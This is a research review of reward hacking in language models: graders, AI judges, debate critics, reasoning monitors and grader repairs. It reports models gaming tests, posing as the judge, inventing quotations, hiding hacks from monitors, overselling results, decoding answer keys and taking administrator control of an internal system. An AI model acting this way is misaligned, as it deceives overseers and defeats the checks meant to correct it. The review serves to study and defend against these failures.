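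The sceptic's main evidence that models act on reflex was the verbal mannerisms of chatbots, which probably began as easy ways to please an AI judge. If a user objects to a mannerism, Fable 5 can explain accurately why it annoys them, but then repeats it. A model trying to please the user, or to impress a judge who cared whether the user was pleased, would stop.

The sceptic put the complaints of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in the same category. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt describes models that oversell their results and do less than he asked, even when he tries to prevent it. The sceptic thought a model with any goal involving Greenblatt's satisfaction would have adapted to his instructions.

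GPT-5.6 Sol cheated heavily in METR's tests, but the sceptic had never seen it cheat in everyday programming. The proposed explanation is that models learn to recognise graded episodes, which have a clear task, an automatic score and nobody to talk to, and pursue reward mainly in those.

A researcher who co-wrote the metagaming study replied that evidence across models increasingly contradicted the idea that training leaves them with only a bundle of habits. He thought the sceptic relied too much on personal experience, and that other users regularly see models reward hack in ordinary coding. He added that developers probably train models on software design with AI judges and rubrics, so good behaviour there need not be a lucky side effect of training on tests.

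His best evidence was the contrastive study. The planted documents described arbitrary choices, such as using single quotation marks, as rewarded, and the rewarded choices differed between copies of the same model. Each copy's behavior followed its own documents, which a reflex learned in training could not explain.

The sceptic accepted the contrastive study and had cited it in the original argument. The two sides still disagreed about how often, outside graded settings, models pursue what they believe the grader wants. The evidence for pursuit comes from studies of belief and metagaming, which mostly tested o3 before safety training, on tasks that resemble its training. The evidence for reflexes comes from finished models in ordinary conversations, and nobody had measured it systematically.

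Anthropic's steering result partly supports both accounts. Fable 5's mannerisms weakened when researchers suppressed its representation of a grader, so they are not wholly separate from its beliefs about graders. But that is different from the model changing its mannerisms because of something it learned, which, by the sceptic's account, it did not do.

The boundary between reflex and pursuit may also move with training. More varied training would make reflexes respond to more features of their context, and a reflex that responds to enough of them begins to look like pursuit. Similarly, in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward prevails over local skills once diversity passes a critical level.

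The sceptic also objected to the idea of metagaming itself, because a prompt doesn't specify what lies outside its scenario. A model therefore has to guess the author's intentions, which already counts as reasoning from outside the scenario. A sensible reader of an ambiguous exam question would do the same. The study's author agreed that the definition needed work, but said that many cases are clear enough, such as a model that refrains from cheating on a capability test because a monitor might catch it.

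Some of the disagreement can be tested. The sceptic reported that when Claude models received a task along with a numerical score from an AI judge, they fixated on the score and found solutions that satisfied the judge but missed the point of the task. When they received the judge's rubric as background reading instead of a score, their solutions were much closer to what the sceptic wanted. This was an informal observation, not an experiment.

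Other features of a task could explain the same contrast. Greenblatt often leaves agents to work alone for a long time on very hard problems, and he reports that cheating becomes more likely as the agents do more work. He expects fewer problems when somebody works closely with the model on typical software tasks. Training episodes scored by tests also tend to be long, difficult and unattended, so a model that cheats in them might be responding to any of those conditions or to the score. Researchers could vary these one at a time, starting by running the same task at the same length with and without a visible score.

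## Must graders become less reliable as AI outperforms them?

A grader that can't understand the work has to judge it by its appearance. As AI systems improve, people and older models will understand less of what they produce, and the systems will get better at predicting what looks right to a grader. Some researchers conclude that graders' errors must grow as models outperform them, and that the reward for targeting the grader will grow too.

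A judge can become much worse at catching mistakes and still reward them in fewer episodes, if the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gets half its tasks wrong and its judge passes 10% of the wrong answers. The judge then rewards a wrong answer in 5% of episodes. A later model gets only 10% of tasks wrong, but its mistakes are so convincing that the judge passes 40% of them, so it rewards a wrong answer in 4% of episodes.

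The incentive to exploit the judge has still grown, because a wrong answer now outscores honest work on any task where honest work passes less than 40% of the time. That threshold used to be 10%.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The usual argument that graders can stay reliable is that checking work is often much easier than producing it. Finding the factors of a large number can take a computer years, but multiplying them together to check takes an instant. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formally written proof, applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a student or from a system that outperforms every living mathematician. A test suite also runs the same checks every time, no matter who or what wrote the code.

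Checkers of this kind can be very accurate. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) ran an AI data analyst on 153 questions with known numerical answers, then compared automatic graders with one person's reading of every transcript. No grader accepted any of the 81 answers that the person judged wrong. Their only mistakes were rejecting some of the 72 right answers. A simple program that took the last number in the output accepted 19 of the right answers, a version that searched more carefully accepted 62, and an AI model that read the whole output accepted 70.

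Nobody had trained the analyst against these graders, though. The more careful program compares up to three numbers with the answer key and accepts the closest, so a model in training could learn to offer three guesses. Fixed checkers don't weaken as models improve, but a stronger model can find more of their existing gaps. Even a proof checker only confirms the statement as written, which may differ from what its writer meant.

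For some work, checking is not much easier than producing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI judge that has to decide whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. If the judge finds a mistake in the reasoning, the answer may still be right, so the judge has to solve the problem itself to find out. Confirming that a large program has no security flaw is also hard, because no single observation can prove it the way one example can prove that a flaw exists. Nobody can quickly check advice whose consequences take years to appear, such as advice on the supply-chain decisions that worried Cotra.

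Judges can also improve, because developers can replace them with newer models, train them or give them tools. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are also better critics.

### Early experiments with weaker supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong student model copies the mistakes of a weaker supervisor. They fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, then scored the students against the correct answers. The students often did better than their supervisors. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks when the researchers added a training term that let it keep confident answers that contradicted its labels. Larger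 students also agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes. The results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, which is a reward model's task.

This seems to make the human simulator, the reporter that learns to repeat people's errors, less likely. But Burns and colleagues caution that future models may imitate human errors much more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. Their student models also learned from fixed labels, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any of the model's own answers that the supervisor wrongly approves.

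Wen and colleagues studied that situation with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for outputs that people are predicted to like. The judges had three to ten minutes to decide whether a program or an answer about a long text was correct. After RLHF, they approved more of the models' work, though the models were no better at the tasks. The rate at which they approved incorrect work rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write programs that were harder to read.

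These models were far from superhuman, so a model can mislead its judges without outperforming them. More time would probably have helped the judges, but developers who need a great many scores can't give people long for each one.

Models have since become much better persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results don't measure whether a model can get a faulty program past a reviewer, but they suggest that it could defend a wrong answer more skilfully than the person grading it could question it.

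### When the model pulls ahead of its judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard math problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They kept the judge fixed and gave it no answer key. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model had learned to insert comments posing as the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the hacking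 developed faster.

The argument for growing errors predicts this, but during training the model both got better at mathematics and had more practice at getting high marks from this particular judge. Researchers could separate the two effects by training the same model with an answer key until it was equally good at mathematics, then measuring how accurately the judge marked its work.

Other evidence supports this. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that measured oversight in four games, including debates and attempts to hide a backdoor in code. In all four, overseers succeeded less often as the system they oversaw grew stronger.

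However, the judge's own quality may matter more than the size of the gap. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems. The judges were other AI models, nearly all at least as large as the model in training, and they saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the smaller model's results on 200 new problems after 150 training steps with four of the judges.

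| Judge | Answers the judge accepts, before and after | Answers that are correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

If the gap between judge and model determined how quickly the judge became unreliable, a judge further ahead of the model should have stayed reliable longer. Wang chose two pairs of training set-ups in advance to test this, and in both pairs the judge that was further ahead became unreliable sooner. In one pair, it got halfway to accepting every wrong answer 3.5 times sooner than the more accurate judge with a smaller lead.

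Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less by the end (correlation −0.69). The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its confidence interval included zero. Judge size was also a poor guide across model families, as the two 7-billion-parameter judges in the table show.

Wang acknowledges that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. The study also provides little evidence about a model that outperforms its judge, because its only judge smaller than the model could solve about as many problems as the model could. The smaller model's accuracy did not clearly improve even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so its flat accuracy is not specific to bad judging. The most accurate judge also made some surprising errors, such as accepting a tidy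 solution that ended by adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

### Giving the judge a critic

A stronger model can mislead its judge, but another copy of the model might be able to help the judge. This is the idea behind debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained their model to write a solution as Alice and a short critique of that solution as Bob. Bob's reward was the share of the judge's votes that Alice did not win.

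The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with Bob's critiques, and 77.3% with an answer key, so the critiques closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, with the critiques, accuracy stayed close to its peak as training continued, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. With the weakened judge, a single critique gave less protection, but letting Alice reply to it restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge.

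The critiques were not especially honest. In some runs the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and in others to argue against every solution, but he ended up attacking and nitpicking either way. In front of the weakened judge, he made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Before the researchers limited the length of critiques, Bob won almost every debate by writing more, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

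They also tested whether Bob knew more than he could convey to the judge. When they trained him with an answer key, he learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. A judge can therefore reach the wrong verdict even with a helper that knows the right one.

Elasky and colleagues tested critics without any training. The same model wrote the answers and criticised them, and a weaker model judged the answers. The researchers compared this with letting the model defend its own answer unopposed. The last column shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

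| Model that answers and criticises | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points |

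The last two changes could be due to chance. The Claude and Gemini pairs worked on visual logic puzzles and the others on programming problems, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the judges furthest behind in ability gained as much from the critic as any others. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points.

Elasky and colleagues think that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its objections instead of treating them as one more opinion. Neither condition held in the two pairs that did not benefit. They present this as a hypothesis because five pairs can't establish a general rule.

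People may use critics better than weak AI models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference for debate. If it holds generally, experiments with weak AI judges understate how much debate could help human graders.

### Reading a stronger model's reasoning

A weaker model can sometimes catch a stronger one by reading its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a far more capable OpenAI model during its training on coding tasks. The stronger model found two hacks that worked in almost every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the test runner skip the tests.

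GPT-4o caught 95% of these hacks when it could see the model's reasoning as well as its actions. When it could see only the actions, it caught 60% of the hacks overall and 40% of the early exits. The model often stated its plan openly in its reasoning, and reading a stated plan to fake a result takes much less programming skill than working out from the code that the model faked one.

The 95% figure covers only the two hacks that the researchers could find afterwards with a simple text search. It doesn't include hacks that both the researchers and GPT-4o missed.

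In a separate experiment, the researchers made the monitor part of the grader by penalising a less advanced model whenever GPT-4o flagged its reasoning. With a little of this training, the model became more capable and hacked no more than before. With more training, it kept hacking but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. A monitor that detects hacking well when it only observes can therefore stop detecting it once its verdicts affect the reward.

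Newer models sometimes leave things out of their written reasoning even without that pressure. For example, Anthropic detected awareness of a grader in Claude Opus 4.8 that the model had not written down.

Monitors can also fail for reasons that have little to do with their ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models on detecting a signal that a 20-line program could find every time. Even when the signal was strongest, the models averaged 60.9%, not far above chance, and the best reached 70%. More capable models did not do noticeably better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. When told what to compare, the models made almost no mistakes on the comparison itself. Supplying the whole procedure still left a gap of 16.2 points, which the study does not explain.

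### When a grader disagrees with people

Researchers often measure an AI grader's errors by how much it disagrees with people. This measure gets worse as AI graders improve, because the person may be the one who is wrong or may be applying a different standard.

Human graders also disagree with one another. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) examined a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, with each student's exam marked by two people. The two totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, while the best AI grader differed from the average of the two by 1.64 points. That comparison favours the AI, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors, but the AI still did better in a fairer test that treated it as a third grader.

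On the same exam, a short added instruction to be harsh, which included never giving partial credit to work that didn't run, pushed 14 of 17 open-weight models outside the usable range. Three of them gave almost every student zero. Larger models were not reliably more robust. But light training on about 3,900 marked answers, with no increase in model size, brought five small models level with a human grader or better and made them almost unaffected by harsh instructions.

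Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, compared seven AI graders with teaching assistants on 56 student projects, marked out of 100. All the AI graders were harsher on average:

| AI grader | Average difference from the teaching assistants' marks | Correlation with their marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
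| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 |

By the size of the disagreement, Haiku 4.5 is one of the best graders here and Opus 5.5 one of the worst. But Opus 5.5's ranking of the projects was the closest to the teaching assistants' ranking, and Haiku 4.5's was the furthest from it. In a separate test, Alexander gave the graders a project with fabricated data, which the rubric says should score zero. Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%, while the other six graders gave it zero.

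The comparison doesn't show whose marks were fairer. The assistants may have been generous on purpose because the students were still learning, and the AI graders had no record of whether the students' code ran. For training, marking every project down by the same amount matters much less than ranking projects in the wrong order.

Even the strict graders gave high scores to some faulty work. Alexander made seven copies of a finished project and put a different fault in each. The original scored 95% on average. The copy with fabricated data scored 14%, but the one with a false main finding scored 92%, and the one that claimed a statistical adjustment the model no longer contained scored 90%. Some of these faults deserve only a small penalty under the rubric, but a false main finding seems to deserve more than three points off.

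### Constant errors and a shrinking reward for honest work

Even if graders never get worse, their errors can account for a growing share of the reward a model has left to gain. In the earlier example, the grader errs in 2% of episodes, and an exploit earns 0.5 more than honest work. If those figures stay constant, exploits add an average of 0.01 per episode, however good the model is at its tasks.

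In the other 98% of episodes, the grader is sound and honest work succeeds a fraction h of the time. Getting better at the task can add at most 0.98 × (1 − h) reward per episode. When h is 50%, this is 0.49, so exploits account for 0.01 / (0.49 + 0.01), or 2%, of the reward the AI could still gain. When h is 99%, getting better at the task can add only 0.0098, so exploits account for 0.01 / (0.0098 + 0.01), or about half.

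| Honest success with a sound grader | Reward left from better honest work | Reward available from exploits | Exploits' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.490 | 0.010 | 2% |
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.010 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.0098 | 0.010 | about 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.010 | 91% |

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found a similar concentration, since most of the problems that o3 could not solve reliably were faulty.

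A larger share doesn't by itself make an exploit spread faster. In the simple growth model for a single task, the speed depends on the selection gap, which is still 0.5. But as honest success rises, the model has less to learn from sound problems, because algorithms such as GRPO learn nothing from a problem when every attempt passes. With eight attempts per problem, about 99% of sound problems have a mix of passes and failures when honest success is 50%, but fewer than 8% do when it is 99%. Faulty problems therefore make up more of what the model still learns from.

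Developers can avoid this by replacing tasks that the model has mastered with harder ones, which lowers the rate of honest success again. That works only if the new graders are as good as the old ones. Harder tasks are often harder to grade, so the 2% might rise as developers move to them.

### Do more capable models hack more often?

If weaker judging and saturation were the main influences, more capable models should hack more often. The three studies behind Rogero's mixed verdict used different tests. A report by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found more hacking among stronger models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a test that models can pass only by cheating, found the same pattern, except for Claude models. *SpecBench*, which uses long coding tasks, found less hacking among stronger models.

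The studies may disagree partly because their tasks differ. A more capable model is better at finding exploits, but it also succeeds honestly more often, so it has less to gain from them. No model can pass the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* honestly, so greater capability there only helps a model find exploits. On tasks that a strong model can do properly, its reduced need for exploits can outweigh its greater skill at finding them. This would also fit Thaman's finding that models exploit more on harder versions of the same tasks. It doesn't explain why different developers' models are the exceptions in different studies, but that may reflect how each company trains its models.

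The evidence is clearer that hacks are becoming more sophisticated. Early systems found their exploits more or less by accident. Rogero describes how Claude Opus 4.6, working on a test of web research, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then tried to find the answer key online and decode it. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen.

Sophisticated hacks also make it harder to measure how often models hack, because a study can count only the hacks that somebody recognises. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months. At first they used it to pass messages to one another, and later they had administrator control. OpenAI didn't notice until the system crashed in early July 2026. A lower measured rate among stronger models could mean that they hack less, or that the people and monitors counting hacks miss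 more.

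## Does repairing a grader remove the pressure or move it?

Developers who find a flaw in a grader can rewrite its tests, hire better judges or add a second model to catch cheating. Cotra expects such repairs to make a model safer in everyday use and to stop most ordinary failures, such as prejudiced remarks or an agent deleting a whole codebase. But she argues that the model would still have a reason to manipulate whoever grades it. If a company hired more thoughtful judges, for example, the model would sometimes see a way to manipulate them that they would miss.

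In the appendices on Cold Takes, Cotra works through several repairs. In one, a model answers questions from young schoolchildren while older children grade its honesty, then answers the older children while teenagers grade it, and so on. The hope is that the model learns to be honest because someone better informed is always grading it. Cotra replies that a model that understands its situation would know that the series of graders ends, and could act as if the best judges available to its developers were grading every answer.

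Developers could also change the recorded reward when they discover an old cheat. Cotra expects the model to respond by avoiding the cheats somebody might discover later. Developers could instead stage fake opportunities to edit the scores and punish the model for taking them. That would probably prevent some real cheating, since the model could not always tell a fake opportunity from a real one. But people can only stage opportunities that they understand. If the model found a security flaw using knowledge its developers lacked, it could be fairly sure that they had not staged it.

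On a single task, a repair removes the pressure if honest work then passes more often than the best remaining exploit. Otherwise, it moves the pressure to that exploit. Suppose honest work passes 40% of the time and three exploits pass 100%, 80% and 30% of the time. If developers close only the first exploit, the model moves to the second. If they close both, honest work passes more often than the third. On a harder task, where honest work passes 10% of the time, the third exploit would still pass more often. Developers therefore don't have to close every exploit, but they have to close more of them on harder tasks.

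The main methods for repairing graders affect exploits in different ways:

| Method | What developers do | Effect on exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Fix a flaw once somebody has found it | Closes one exploit |
| Stress test | Rescore an output after changing its form but not its content | Exposes exploits that rely on form, so that developers can close them |
| Ensemble | Average the scores of several graders | Lowers the gain from exploits that fool only some of them |
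| Monitor in the reward | Penalise or discard episodes that a second grader flags | Lowers the gain from any exploit the monitor recognises |
| Adversarially trained grader | Train a detector against a model that searches for exploits | Lowers the gain from exploits like those the search found |
| Inoculation prompting | Tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed | Leaves the gain as it was but changes what the model learns |

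Developers apply all of these to every episode, unlike audits, which recheck only a few.

### Patches, ensembles and a trained auditor

Patching a grader is only as effective as the search for flaws that precedes it. In the PRIME experiments, for example, the model switched to exploiting the one weakness that the patches had not fixed.

A learned reward model has no faulty line of code to fix, so developers have to retrain it on examples of exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* compares this retraining with other repairs. The researchers first trained a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. Alongside it they trained a small classifier, the Auditor, to estimate the probability that a response is genuine from the reward model's internal activity. The Hacker received more reward if it fooled the Auditor,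 and the Auditor kept training on the Hacker's latest exploits and on older ones that had been hard to detect.

They then trained a separate model in the usual way, but with its reward reduced whenever the Auditor was suspicious:

reduced reward = reward model's score × (Auditor's probability that the response is genuine)^γ

In one test, the reward model scored genuine and exploitative responses almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor assigned the genuine responses an average probability of 89% of being genuine, and the exploitative ones 21%. With γ = 2, a response at 89% keeps 79% of its score, and one at 21% keeps about 4%.

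The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means tricks such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming | Programs that pass hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
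| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor may have done better than the retrained reward model because it read the reward model's internal activity, which separated genuine responses from exploits much better than its scores did. The researchers say the retrained model did worse because retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, but they froze the Auditor before the final training, so it was a one-time fix too. Even with the Auditor, the model gamed code almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

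The method needs access to a reward model's internals, so it can't protect a test suite. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or padded answers recognised the other fairly well, but detection carried over poorly between either of these and code gaming. Developers would therefore need examples of each broad kind of exploit.

Ensembles reduced both kinds of exploit less than the Auditor did, and lowered helpfulness by 12 points. Suppose an exploit adds 1.0 to the score from one of five reward models. Averaging cuts the gain to 0.2. If all five share the weakness, the gain is still 1.0. The most widely shared errors therefore raise the average score most, and reward models trained on the same human preferences are likely to share many errors, as AI judges from different companies do. Tests and AI judges might share fewer, but nobody has shown how much combining them in an ensemble would help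 during training.

### Changing the form and keeping the content

If a judge likes an answer because it has bullet points, the score should fall when somebody rewrites the same answer as paragraphs. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this idea into a test. They make five versions of a response with a different format but the same meaning and nearly the same length. They make five more that keep the format and change the content, by paraphrasing it or reducing it to its main points. If F is the average drop in score from changing the format and C is the average drop from changing the content, they calculate

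G = F / (F + C)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A high G means that the score depended mostly on format. In their example of a good summary, F is 0.08 and C is 0.15, so G is about 0.35. In their example of an exploit, F is 0.31 and C is −0.12, which makes G about 1.6, although they describe it as a number between 0 and 1. The formula evidently needs some adjustment for cases where rewriting the content raises the score.

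They trained models to summarise posts, using a fixed GPT-4 judge as the grader, and the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. Their full system, which combines the stress test with two other detectors, usually raised an alarm roughly three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. On 1,200 examples that people had labelled, about one alarm in four was false, and the system missed about a fifth of the real cases.

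When the system raised an alarm, it could switch judges at random, penalise heavy formatting or filter the training data. Akter and colleagues report that this raised the share of responses people preferred by 8.3 points. Stress tests are best at catching exploits that depend on the features they vary. Changing the format would not expose a confident false claim, for example, because the claim is false in any format.

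### Putting a monitor in the reward

A monitor can catch many kinds of exploits if it is accurate enough, and the benchmark *Steering RL Training* measures how accurate it has to be. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the kind of loophole used in *SimHack*, a test function that the model can replace. The untrained model hacked, or tried to, in 0.09% of attempts. After 200 training steps without protection, it hacked in about 79% of attempts at new problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function.

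The researchers tried two ways to use a monitor. The first subtracted a penalty, equal to the reward for a correct solution, from the reward of each flagged attempt. The second discarded flagged attempts so they did not affect the update. The researchers ran each combination three times.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Result with a penalty | Result with discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full set of correct tests | 100% | about 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
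| A probe of the model's internal activity | about 80% with a penalty | 0% hacking | one run in three learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | about 50% | some protection | two runs in three learned to hack |

They also made the perfect monitor less accurate by flipping some of its verdicts. At 90% accuracy, a penalty left average hacking at 15%, because one of the three runs learned to hack. The less accurate probe did better, perhaps because it picked up early signs of hacking, though three runs are too few to be sure.

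Simple arithmetic shows why penalties and discarding differ. Let R be the reward for passing and P the penalty. Suppose the exploit always passes, honest work passes a fraction h of the time, and the monitor flags a fraction d of exploits and a fraction f of honest attempts. The exploit earns R − dP on average, and honest work earns hR − fP. Honest work therefore earns more if

P > R(1 − h) / (d − f)

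The untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems. With h = 20%, and a monitor that is equally accurate on exploits and honest work, the penalty has to exceed these values:

| Monitor accuracy | Smallest penalty that makes honest work pay | The same on an impossible task (h = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 × R | 1.0 × R |
| 90% | 1.0 × R | 1.25 × R |
| 70% | 2.0 × R | 2.5 × R |
| 50% | no penalty is enough | no penalty is enough |

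The benchmark's penalty was exactly R, which is borderline when the monitor catches 90% of hacks. In the run that went wrong, a hack earned 0.8 on average, while an honest failure earned 0.5 for correctly formatted code. The researchers calculate that a penalty one-third larger would have lowered the hack's average to −0.1. It would also have punished honest attempts more heavily when the monitor flagged them by mistake.

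The researchers saw less hacking than the arithmetic predicts. At 70% accuracy, the exploit should have clearly increased reward, yet the only penalty run that ended with more than 20% hacking was the one at 90% accuracy. Hacks were so rare at the start that whether a run found a rewarding one in time was probably a matter of chance.

In the simple growth model, discarding the hacks a monitor catches slows an exploit's spread but doesn't stop it. If the monitor catches nine hacks in ten, the tenth still earns full reward, and no bad score offsets it. Four runs that discarded flagged hacks ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with one run that penalized them. In some of the discarding runs, an inaccurate monitor had thrown out so much of each batch that the few hacks it missed dominated the update.

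Both methods can reduce coding skill, because monitors also flag honest work. To the researchers' surprise, models trained with the perfect monitor solved more new problems than a model trained without the loophole. Among the other monitors, lower accuracy went with worse coding (the correlation between accuracy and coding performance was 0.75 with penalties and 0.83 with discarding). At equal accuracy, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties, a noticeable difference given that the model solved only about 12% of the test problems before training.

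Repairing the grader also moved the pressure in some runs. In runs where hacking took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training, and it changed little in the others. In one run, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the Haiku judge was usually wrong about answers that long. In another, hacks that got past the probe tended to contain more comments, including some that misdescribed the code. More generally, training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal its exploits. The researchers had too few runs to show that evasion caused the hacking here.

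Small experiments like this one are a limited test of Cotra's argument. The perfect monitor shows that the pressure can disappear when the grader has no exploitable errors, which Cotra accepts in principle. Qwen3-4B answered without written reasoning and probably did not think about who was scoring it, so the benchmark can't show what a model would do if it could work out how its monitor behaves.

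### Permitting the exploit

Inoculation prompting doesn't depend on the grader being accurate, and a general permission to hack also covers exploits that nobody has found. *Steering RL Training* tested whether models stopped hacking once the researchers removed the permission. The protection was modest and varied widely between runs. Some models rarely hacked afterwards, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt described the loophole and told the model that its only aim was to pass the tests. It also reduced coding performance the most, probably because the models spent their training exploiting the loophole instead of solving problems.

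This is compatible with Anthropic's more encouraging finding that inoculation prompts reduced the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to cheat. The benchmark didn't measure wider misbehaviour, and Anthropic's experiments didn't measure whether the exploit itself persisted. A model might keep using a trick in code without becoming more willing to sabotage or blackmail.

### Hacking that no grader rewarded

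All these methods assume that models learn to hack because a grader rewards hacks. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) challenges this. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had one incorrect visible test, and the prompt encouraged it to pass the tests even by special-casing them. It hacked 28% of the time. They collected up to ten attempts at each problem, kept only honest solutions, and checked them with an AI judge and by hand. The manual check caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed.

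They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 honest solutions, including the reasoning that led to them, but removed the encouragement to hack from the prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more often than before. When they left the encouragement in, training on the same solutions made the model hack less.

The difference probably lies in the reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model considered adding special cases to get around the wrong test, then wrote a correct function. Fine-tuning reinforced this reasoning as well as the honest answer. With the encouragement removed, nothing in the prompt explained the preoccupation with tests, so the model learned to reason this way about ordinary problems.

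Inoculation prompting uses the same effect in the other direction by adding an instruction that explains the bad behaviour. The study found that training on honest solutions without the encouraging prompt produced almost as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt. But as one commenter pointed out, the training on hacks kept the prompt that asked for them. That makes it close to inoculation prompting, so it is a poor measure of how much hacking a model can learn from hacks.

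The result has other limits. The researchers didn't train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible. When they trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often, on the same data, hacking fell, though by less than when they kept the encouraging prompt. They consider it almost certain that this effect is not why frontier models hack today. They also fine-tuned on selected examples, so the training never included a failed hack that could make hacking less likely. Reinforcement learning with an accurate grader would include such failures.

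Still, something similar happened during reinforcement learning in *Steering RL Training*. Even when the perfect monitor discarded every hack, the model learned to replace the test function in attempts that also solved the problem. Those attempts were correct, so they were rewarded. The update then strengthened the replacement too, and some hacking returned. This did not happen when training penalized the hacks.

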